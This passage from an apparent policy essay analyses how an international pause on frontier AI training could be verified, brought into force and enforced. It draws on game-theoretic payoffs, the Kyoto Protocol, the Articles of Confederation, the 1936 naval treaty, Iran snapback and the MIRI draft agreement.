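Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even reliable detection would leave no way to enforce a pause on a large, powerful state. If so, the system Anthropic is waiting for would not solve the problem. Gan's answer is that the other state's threat to resume training can be enough to enforce a pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating that nobody discovers in time. If the other country catches the cheating in time, the cheater ends up in the race. With a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, no better than the joint pause.

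That is a low standard for deterrence, but it may not reassure the honest state, because the other side would still succeed 68 percent of the time if it cheated anyway. By Gan's figures, even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would miss about half of the follower's breaches that began on the first day. He chose the payoffs for illustration, and a government that feared AI more would pay for better checks. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that states should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the sensible choice.

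Anthropic weakens its condition by not saying which standard it would accept. A rival can't tell whether inspectors in every frontier lab and a reasonably complete chip census would be enough, or whether Anthropic would insist on chips that no government could tamper with. If the company named the checks it would accept, others would know what to build, and critics could see whether it kept asking for more.

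## What can the last state needed demand?

A state that waits until the others have signed may be able to demand something in return for its signature. In the ten-state example, each state that pauses loses 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. Suppose the pledge needs eight signatures and seven states have signed. Until an eighth signs, the pledge binds nobody and everyone gets 0. Once an eighth signs, each member gets 8 × 3 − 10 = 14, so the eighth signature is worth 14 to each of the first seven, or 98 in all.

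If two of the other three states refuse on any terms, only the third can complete the pledge. It is then a pivotal state, one whose joining would meet the activation condition. It would gain 14 by signing without payment, but it could ask the seven for almost 98 in total and still leave them slightly better off than with no pause. When a state uses a pivotal position to extract concessions, economists call it hold-up.

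The last state would probably have to settle for less. If the other seven bargained as a bloc and split the total gain of 112 evenly with it, they would pay it 42 in total and keep 8 each. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide some money and another can only accept or leave both with nothing, people often reject very lopsided offers. Voters might also reject a treaty that gave nearly all the gains to one country.

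The payment itself does not reduce the total gain, because eight members gain 112 however they divide it. But the prospect of the payment does harm earlier by giving every willing state a reason to hold back, since a state that signs early gives up its chance of being last.

### Waiting for someone else to sign

If all three outsiders are willing to join, none of them can demand 98, because the seven could turn to another. But if only one signs, it gets 14 while the two that stay out get 24 each, so each would prefer that another sign. If they decide at the same time and each signs with the same probability, none of them can gain by changing its decision when that probability is about 42 percent. There is then a 19 percent chance that nobody signs and all ten states get 0.

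The seven could end the wait by offering a little over 10 to whichever outsider signs first. That state would do better than the two that stayed out, and each of the seven would pay only about 1.4. Competition among the outsiders cuts the price of the last signature from nearly 98 to about 10. In the best-known case of hold-up over a treaty's entry into force, the country holding out had no such competition.

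### How Russia came to decide Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya put the American share at 36.1 percent and the Russian share at 17.4 percent in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*. At first, neither country's ratification was essential.

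That changed in March 2001, when President George W. Bush told senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy (Bush 2001, *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*). The remaining industrialised countries had produced 63.9 percent of the group's emissions, but only 46.5 percent without Russia.

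Joining would have required very little of Russia. The Kyoto Protocol let it emit as much as it had in 1990, and by 1999 the post-Soviet economic collapse had left its emissions 38 percent below that level. Russia could sell the unused allowance to other countries. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites 2001 estimates that this could bring in $4 billion to $35 billion a year. After the United States, a likely buyer, had dropped out, a 2004 estimate was $150 million to $2 billion. The American refusal therefore made Russia's ratification more valuable to everyone else but reduced what Russia could expect to earn from joining.

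Russia used its position almost at once, threatening at talks in Marrakesh in November 2001 to block agreement unless it could count more of the carbon its forests absorb, as edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks* reported. According to Fallow of the *New Zealand Herald*, Russia got a larger allowance by arguing that an earlier meeting had made a mistake.

In September 2002 the Russian prime minister promised that Russia would soon ratify the Kyoto Protocol. A year later, President Vladimir Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow without giving a date for ratification, and joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol and compared it to Auschwitz.

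### The May 2004 agreement

The European Union, the protocol's most active supporter, was also negotiating Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). It complained that cheap natural gas gave Russian metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, the EU had set six conditions in October 2003, all about opening Russia's energy market.

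Russia and the EU settled on 21 May 2004, and the EU dropped most of its conditions. Russia agreed to raise the price of gas for its industrial users from $27 per 1,000 cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010. The EU had originally wanted domestic prices to match export prices, which were over $100, according to an *Economist* article on European Sources Online. On the day of the settlement, Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol.

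Russia's cabinet sent the protocol to parliament in September, and the lower house approved it by 334 votes to 73. Russia delivered its ratification to the United Nations on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

### Did Russia trade one for the other?

Putin said the WTO and Kyoto were not linked. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid*, he immediately added that the EU "has met us halfway" over the WTO and that this could only help Russia's position on Kyoto. His envoy to the EU had tied ratification to Russia's interests in other areas, including the WTO. In January 2004 a European commissioner, Günter Verheugen, had told a German parliamentary committee that Russia seemed to want a political package instead of a formal link. An economist at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, told Henry and Sundstrom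 that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world prices for gas.

The evidence against a simple exchange is also substantial. The EU made its concession six months before Russia ratified, with only a promise in return. *Russia Takes First Steps Toward Joining Kyoto Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a Putin aide was still sending Illarionov's report to outside experts that September, which suggests that some of the Kremlin's doubts were real. In Eurasia Daily Monitor's view, Putin had favoured the treaty anyway. Henry and Sundstrom give weight to his wish to look like a good partner to Europe, but think he would have ratified much earlier if that had been his main motive.

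The EU's concession and Russia's ratification were probably linked informally. Russia had enough reasons to ratify, so the concession probably affected the timing more than the decision itself. The other governments could not know this at the time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank opposed to the protocol, argued in *Russia Isn’t Bluffing on Kyoto* that Russia's objections were sincere, noting that the US Senate had backed much the same ones by 95 votes to 0 in 1997.

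The EU rewarded Russia only for bringing the treaty into force, since Russia did not have to cut its emissions at all. Henry and Sundstrom describe slow, vague preparations after ratification, and Russia was the last industrialised country to submit a full emissions inventory, in 2007. A state that joins an AI pause for an unrelated reward may take its obligations just as lightly, but the other members would depend on it to stop training.

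### Maryland and the western lands

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, needed the approval of all thirteen states. Congress finished the text in November 1777. Some states without claims to western land feared the power of the states that had them, especially Virginia. After New Jersey and Delaware gave in, in late 1778 and early 1779, only Maryland had not approved the Articles, according to Washington College's *March 1, 1781*.

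In September 1780 Congress urged the states with western claims to give some of them up, and Virginia agreed to cede its lands north of the Ohio River. Maryland was under pressure too. When it asked the French navy for help against raids in the Chesapeake Bay, the French minister replied that it should ratify. Maryland's ratification act, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Maryland Signs, 1 March 1781* (2024), acknowledged a common complaint that the state's refusal encouraged the enemy to go on fighting, but it still reserved the state's claim to a share of the western lands.

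Maryland's demand is easier to defend than Russia's because the ceded land went to the union as a whole. Maryland's delay also did limited harm, since Congress kept running the war without the Articles in force.

The states did not repeat the rule in the Constitution of 1787, which took effect among the states that had ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island held out until May 1790. By then the union was operating without it, and the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

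### Taking away the last state's leverage

The most direct remedy for hold-up is to require fewer members than are likely to join, as the Constitution did. If eight of the ten states are willing and the pledge needs seven, no single state can block it. But once seven have joined, the eighth gets 21 by staying out while each member gets 11, so each willing state again has a reason to wait for the others to join.

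Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, models this choice for countries that agree on a threshold before learning how much each would lose by cutting emissions. If even the countries with the most to lose would prefer that everyone cut emissions, the best threshold is usually every country. If some would never join, it is the lowest number that still persuades the willing countries to join. But Kohnz leaves out side payments, so the last country in her model cannot demand payment for joining.

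A country can also use its bargaining power before the treaty opens for signature. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) find that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough influence over the threshold can secure a lower one that lets it stay out.

Members could also keep the threshold at eight but allow themselves to vote to start with seven. That vote would pass, since each of the seven would get 11 instead of 0. The eighth signature would then add only 3 to each member's gain, so the most the last state could demand would fall from 98 to 21. But that state would now lose 7 by joining, so it would no longer sign without payment. The EU partly protected itself in this way when it decided in 2003 to start trading emission permits in January 2005, whether or not Kyoto was in force.

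A rule of equal terms for all members would stop the last state from winning a special exemption. At Marrakesh, the decision on forest credits covered Russia alone. If every country could have claimed the same increase, Russia's request would have weakened the whole treaty and met more resistance. But such a rule could not have prevented the EU's concession on gas, which was part of a separate trade negotiation.

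Equal terms can also prevent a reasonable payment. Suppose a pause would cost the last state 30 instead of 10. It would get 24 − 30 = −6 by joining, so it needs more than 6 from the others. The other seven should be willing to pay about 1 each, since each would gain 14 if it joined. But a state with a cost of 10 could also claim that its cost is 30.

Rewards for joining early give states a reason not to wait. In the experiment at Purdue University, a bonus available only in the first minute led participants to pledge earlier. A treaty could offer its first members permanent seats on its council or a say in writing the inspection rules. But a state confident that only it could complete the pledge could hope to get nearly 98 by waiting, and few rewards would match that. Early rewards would therefore work best if members could also vote to start without the last state.

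A deadline does less to limit the last state's demands than it seems to. If the seven can say "join by midnight on the same terms or the pledge lapses", the last state should sign, since 14 is better than 0. But if the last state makes its demand just before midnight, the seven should accept for the same reason. And if midnight passes without a deal, all eight would gain by extending the deadline.

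Joining on the same day may help more. In Kohnz's model, when some countries would never join, the expected total gain is lower if countries ratify one after another than if they all decide at once, because early decisions can show some willing countries that their own ratification isn't needed. Parliaments vote in public, so governments cannot keep their decisions entirely secret, but they could agree to deposit their ratifications together, as China and the United States did for the Paris Agreement.

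### Two states that are always needed

These remedies offer much less protection against demands from the United States and China. A pause needs both countries, so either could block it by refusing to join, whatever order they join in. Lowering the threshold would not change that, and neither country would believe a threat to start without it. If they ratified on the same day, they would only bargain beforehand instead.

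The other states also have leverage over the last one needed. With Gan's illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for a joint pause and 1 for an open race, each country could give up almost 1.5 and still prefer the pause. The country that fears the race more is in the weaker bargaining position. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Putin had calculated that Europe wanted Kyoto more than he did. A government that warns its own public loudly about AI may similarly have to concede more.

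A concession also affects whether each side keeps its promise. Suppose one country gives the other something worth 1 for as long as the pause lasts. The pause is now worth only 1.5 to the country that gives the concession, so deterring it from cheating takes about a 58 percent chance of catching it in time, up from Gan's 32 percent. For the country that receives the concession, the required chance falls to 22 percent. A large concession could therefore make a pause unworkable even with inspections that would have been good enough without it.

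China would probably ask for looser American controls on chip exports, which have limited its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. It could argue that a country that has stopped training still needs chips to run its existing models. But many of those chips can also train new models. As in Gan's scenario, more computing power would let China catch up faster after a breach, so inspectors would have less time to notice the breach. The United States could offer access to monitored data centres instead, or chips that cannot easily be used for training.

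The United States might ask for a full account of China's chips, including smuggled ones, or for inspections to begin before the halt. Meeting these requests would make the pause easier to trust. Either country could also raise issues that have little to do with AI, such as tariffs, Chinese exports of rare earths or the status of Taiwan.

An American president would face hold-up at home too, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. While seeking Republican votes for New START in 2010, the Obama administration committed about $85 billion over ten years to modernising the nuclear weapons complex. Senator Jon Kyl, who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty, which passed by 71 votes to 26.

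Adding other issues can make a deal possible when the two sides value them differently. The EU cared more about climate and Russia more about trade, so each could give up something it wanted less. A leader who is lukewarm about pausing AI might accept a pause if it came with a trade concession to show voters. But each added issue brings its own opponents and takes time to negotiate. If a government keeps adding demands, its rival may conclude that it never wanted a pause.

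Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol thirty months after the EU approved it. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold during a delay that long.

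## What should happen when a party cheats or leaves?

An activation condition protects states until it is met, but not necessarily afterwards. In the ten-state example, a state that refuses to sign a pledge needing all ten signatures loses the benefits of the whole pause. But if it signs and later leaves while the other nine keep pausing, it gets 27 instead of 20. Negotiators can prevent this with a lapse clause, which automatically ends or suspends the obligation when a stated event occurs.

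### The default rules

If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) supplies the rules. Under Article 55, a treaty among several states does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. If a pause treaty needed both the United States and China to start, and one of them left, the other would stay bound until it took some step of its own.

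The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, but under Article XV it ends if withdrawals leave fewer than 16 parties. This lets a few states leave without releasing the rest. A minimum number of parties alone would work poorly for an AI pause, since 16 states could remain without either leading AI power. A pause treaty could instead end if the United States or China left, and continue if any other states did. The threat to end it is believable because neither country would want to stay paused while the other trained new models.

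Article 60 sets the default rules for cheating. If a treaty has only two parties, either can end or suspend it after a material breach by the other, meaning a violation of a term essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run would qualify, but a late report on one warehouse of chips probably would not. In a treaty with more members, the others must agree unanimously to end it. A single member can suspend the treaty for itself only if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters wrote this test with disarmament treaties in mind, and a leading developer's breach of an AI pause would very likely meet it.

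Article 62, which covers changed circumstances, is much harder to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Rapid AI progress in a country outside the treaty would probably not qualify, because everybody negotiating a pause would foresee it. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use changed circumstances to get out of a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia.

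A state that invokes either article must notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". A government that had just discovered a rival's secret training run would surely claim the exception. But the parties can write faster and clearer rules into the treaty, which would mostly override these defaults.

### When any alarm ends the pause

The simplest lapse clause would release everyone as soon as inspectors reported a breach. This would be a strong deterrent, because a cheat would lose the whole pause. It would also be very fragile, because inspectors could report a breach by mistake, for example after misreading a data centre's power use or failing to find chips that the owner really had scrapped.

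Suppose eight states pause, and inspectors check each of them every quarter for three years, for a total of 96 checks. If each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, and the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.98^96, or 0.14. A pledge that ends at the first reported breach would probably end within three years even if all eight states were honest, and would have only about an even chance of lasting the first year.

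If each alarm triggers a second check that clears nine out of ten innocent states, the false-alarm rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the pause's chance of surviving three years rises to 0.998^96, or 0.83. With only two parties, that chance would be 0.95, compared with 0.62 if any first alarm ended the pause.

The second check would also clear some states that cheated. If each check catches a cheat 80 percent of the time, and both must agree, inspectors confirm a breach in a given quarter only 64 percent of the time. That is still twice the 32 percent that was enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. The more serious problem is delay, because the second check has to finish while an honest state can still catch up.

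The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often states cheat. If each state has a 1 percent chance of cheating in any quarter, only about 29 percent of first alarms are genuine, compared with about 76 percent of those that remain after the second check. A government that resumed training at the first alarm would usually be responding to a mistake, and would itself commit a breach that its rivals could respond to.

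A second check helps less if it repeats the first one's error, for instance by relying on the same faulty meter, so inspectors should use a different kind of evidence, such as a visit after a suspicious satellite image. A full lapse is also open to abuse, because a government that wanted to resume training without taking the blame could provoke or exaggerate an alarm.

### Releasing members only towards the cheat

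The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. France ratified it in 1926 but declared that it would no longer be bound towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. Many other governments made similar reservations, Libya as late as 1971 (United Nations, 1972). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, these reservations generally made the protocol a ban on first use among its parties.

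The reservations to the Geneva Protocol kept one violation from releasing every party from the ban on gas. They also let a state threaten to retaliate in kind, which is one reason Germany and Britain, both with large stocks of gas, did not use it on each other's troops in the Second World War. A state without gas could not make that threat. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when both were parties to the protocol, and Ethiopia had no gas to use in return.

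A pledge to pause AI training cannot lapse towards the violator alone. An army can use gas against one enemy and not another, but a government that resumed training more capable models because China cheated would also be ending its pause towards every other member. Members can still single out the violator by cutting off its supply of chips or its access to shared data centres.

Later treaties abandoned the approach. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) both use the phrase "never under any circumstances", which means that the ban continues whatever another state does (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations.

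Which model suits an AI pause depends on what a government fears. If it mainly fears that a rival will gain power, it will want to be free to train when the rival does. If it thinks an uncontrollable AI could kill everyone, a second country racing to build one makes things worse, and the later conventions are the better model. Governments in a pause will likely weigh these two fears differently, so they may disagree about this clause even if they agree on everything else.

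### A limit that rises by steps

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 was a compromise between keeping a limit and abandoning it. Davis (1936), the American delegate, told the senators considering the treaty that the United States, Britain and France had signed it but Japan and Italy had not (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). The treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any power that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937 (New Zealand Government, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1936).

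When Japan refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, the limit rose to 16 inches, and the United States switched its new battleships to the larger guns. Britain, in a hurry, had already laid down two ships in January designed for 14-inch guns, so its navy got the smaller ones. A state that keeps to the stricter limit before it knows whether others will join can end up at a disadvantage.

Article 25, known as the escalator clause, let each member exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over those limits. The member first had to tell the others what it planned and why, and they all had to consult to keep the excess small. Three months after the first notice, every member was free to exceed the limits.

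By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building larger battleships. On 5 February the three governments asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard 1938). Japan refused to give them.

Hull (1938) admitted in a telegram to London, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had exceeded the limits. He wanted to use the escalator clause anyway, because Japan's refusal to share information affected American security. Britain reasoned in its note that, without assurances, it had to treat the reports as substantially correct. *Navy Strength*, an April 1938 newspaper report on Papers Past, added that France would not exceed 35,000 tons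 unless another European power did. Japanese naval circles gave a reason for silence unrelated to exceeding the limits, saying that a weaker navy needs to keep its plans secret.

On 30 June the three governments agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty said this was higher than Britain had wanted, but the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined in December.

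The suspicion was correct. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The escalator therefore did not let the members match Japan, but it did stop one outsider's secret ship from ending every limit, and the members still had a common ceiling until war broke out the following year.

A pause treaty could copy this by raising its training limit one step, perhaps tenfold, if an outsider trained a model above it. That would be less drastic than letting the treaty lapse, and members would know in advance how far the limit could rise. But a more capable AI model might endanger the country that built it, which a 45,000-ton battleship did not. Each increase would therefore alarm governments worried about AI itself, even as it reassured those worried about their rivals.

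The 1938 case also shows why states should decide in advance how to treat a failure to answer. Japan was not a party and had no duty to answer. Members of a pause would have that duty, so the treaty could treat an unanswered question as grounds for an inspection, though not as proof of a breach.

### Penalties that return automatically

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 dealt with cheating by restoring UN sanctions, a procedure diplomats called snapback. Any government still in the deal could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep its promises. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, whereas under the Council's usual procedure Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions.

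Britain, France and Germany used the procedure for restoring UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal on 28 August 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, while the deal allowed 3.67 percent. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned just over a week later.

The European use of snapback in 2025 worked as designed but achieved less than its designers had hoped. The United States, which had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt. Russia and China called the European move invalid, so two of the countries whose trade mattered most to Iran did not accept the sanctions. Iran's foreign minister said that an arrangement reached in September 2025 to resume inspections no longer applied. Penalties can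 lead a cheat to withdraw the access that the other parties need to find out what it is doing.

For a pause, the obvious penalty would be to restore controls on chip exports. If the United States had loosened them to win China's agreement, the treaty could reinstate them 30 days after a confirmed breach, unless the members voted otherwise. But nobody could recall the chips already delivered. China would also want a penalty for an American breach, and it has fewer goods that are essential to American AI companies, although restricting rare-earth exports might work.

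### Leaving on notice

A withdrawal clause lets a party leave by its own decision, usually after notice. The best known is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and explain what those events are, but no one else has to accept the explanation.

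North Korea is the only member to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed to need only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest in 1993. The other members never settled whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had operated while a member.

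The clause did not require North Korea to give up anything it had acquired while the treaty bound it. A state that left an AI pause would similarly keep its chips, its engineers, and any algorithms it had improved during the pause.

| Treaty | Notice a leaving state must give |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | 6 months |
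| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year |
| Treaty with no withdrawal clause, if a right to leave exists at all | At least 12 months |
| MIRI team's draft AI agreement | 12 months |

### What the MIRI draft requires

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses almost the same wording on extraordinary events as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but sets much heavier conditions for leaving. During the 12 months before withdrawal, the departing state must help the others ensure it cannot train dangerous AI afterwards. Under their supervision, it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country or permanently disable them. After leaving, it still faces what the draft calls protective actions, from sabotage to military strikes, if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier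 treaties.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains the severity by noting that members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, which makes a departing state especially dangerous. Scher and colleagues also list stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as letting each side install switches that permanently shut off the other's chips, or requiring regular approval from several governments for chips to keep running. If relations broke down, an approval system would shut chips off, whereas an ordinary lapse clause would let training resume. But if a state used a permanent switch because of a false alarm, the other side would lose its chips for good.

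If one member suspects another of cheating, the process in the draft begins with a request for an explanation. The suspected state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then call for an inspection, and the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

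These steps are fast, but they include a second check to prevent a hasty response. They would work much better against a small member than a large one. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still rely on its own intelligence agencies, impose sanctions alone and, as a last resort, take protective actions. A snapback rule, under which penalties begin automatically unless both countries vote to waive them, would partly solve this problem.

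The withdrawal terms also treat a victim of cheating like a cheat. Suppose the United States discovered that China was training in secret and decided to leave. The draft would require it to spend a year giving up its chips while China kept training. In practice the United States would break the agreement instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking the steps it thinks its security requires.

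### How long should the notice be?

An easy exit makes a pause safer to join but less likely to last. Suppose a joint pause is worth 2.5 to a state and an open race is worth 1, as in Gan's example, and that being stuck in a pause while a rival trains is worth −2. If the state cannot leave, it should join only if it thinks the rival is less than one-third likely to cheat. If it can leave in time to avoid any harm, it gets at least 1 whatever the rival does, so joining is never worse than staying out. But the rival has the same exit and may use it because of an election, a false alarm or a breakthrough it wants to exploit.

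A long notice period restrains a government that decides openly to leave, provided inspectors keep working until the last day. It does little against a state that means to cheat, because that state would not give notice. The period should be at least as long as the other parties need to restart their own training, which is probably months if they have kept their chips and staff, and much longer if they have not.

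The notice period is dangerous if it also applies to a state responding to a breach. In Gan's example, a leader that discovered the breach on the first day but had to wait out a 12-month notice period would lose its whole lead. A victim should therefore be able to suspend its obligations within weeks of a confirmed breach.

The naval treaty's shared notice period would be useful for open withdrawals. If each state's notice ran separately, a state that took two months to decide whether to follow a departing rival would start training two months behind it. Under Article 25, one state's notice set the date for everyone, so undecided members could use the time to talk without falling behind. In April 1938, *The Times* called that time a "breathing space", according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*, and said there was a "bare possibility" that the larger battleships would prove unnecessary.
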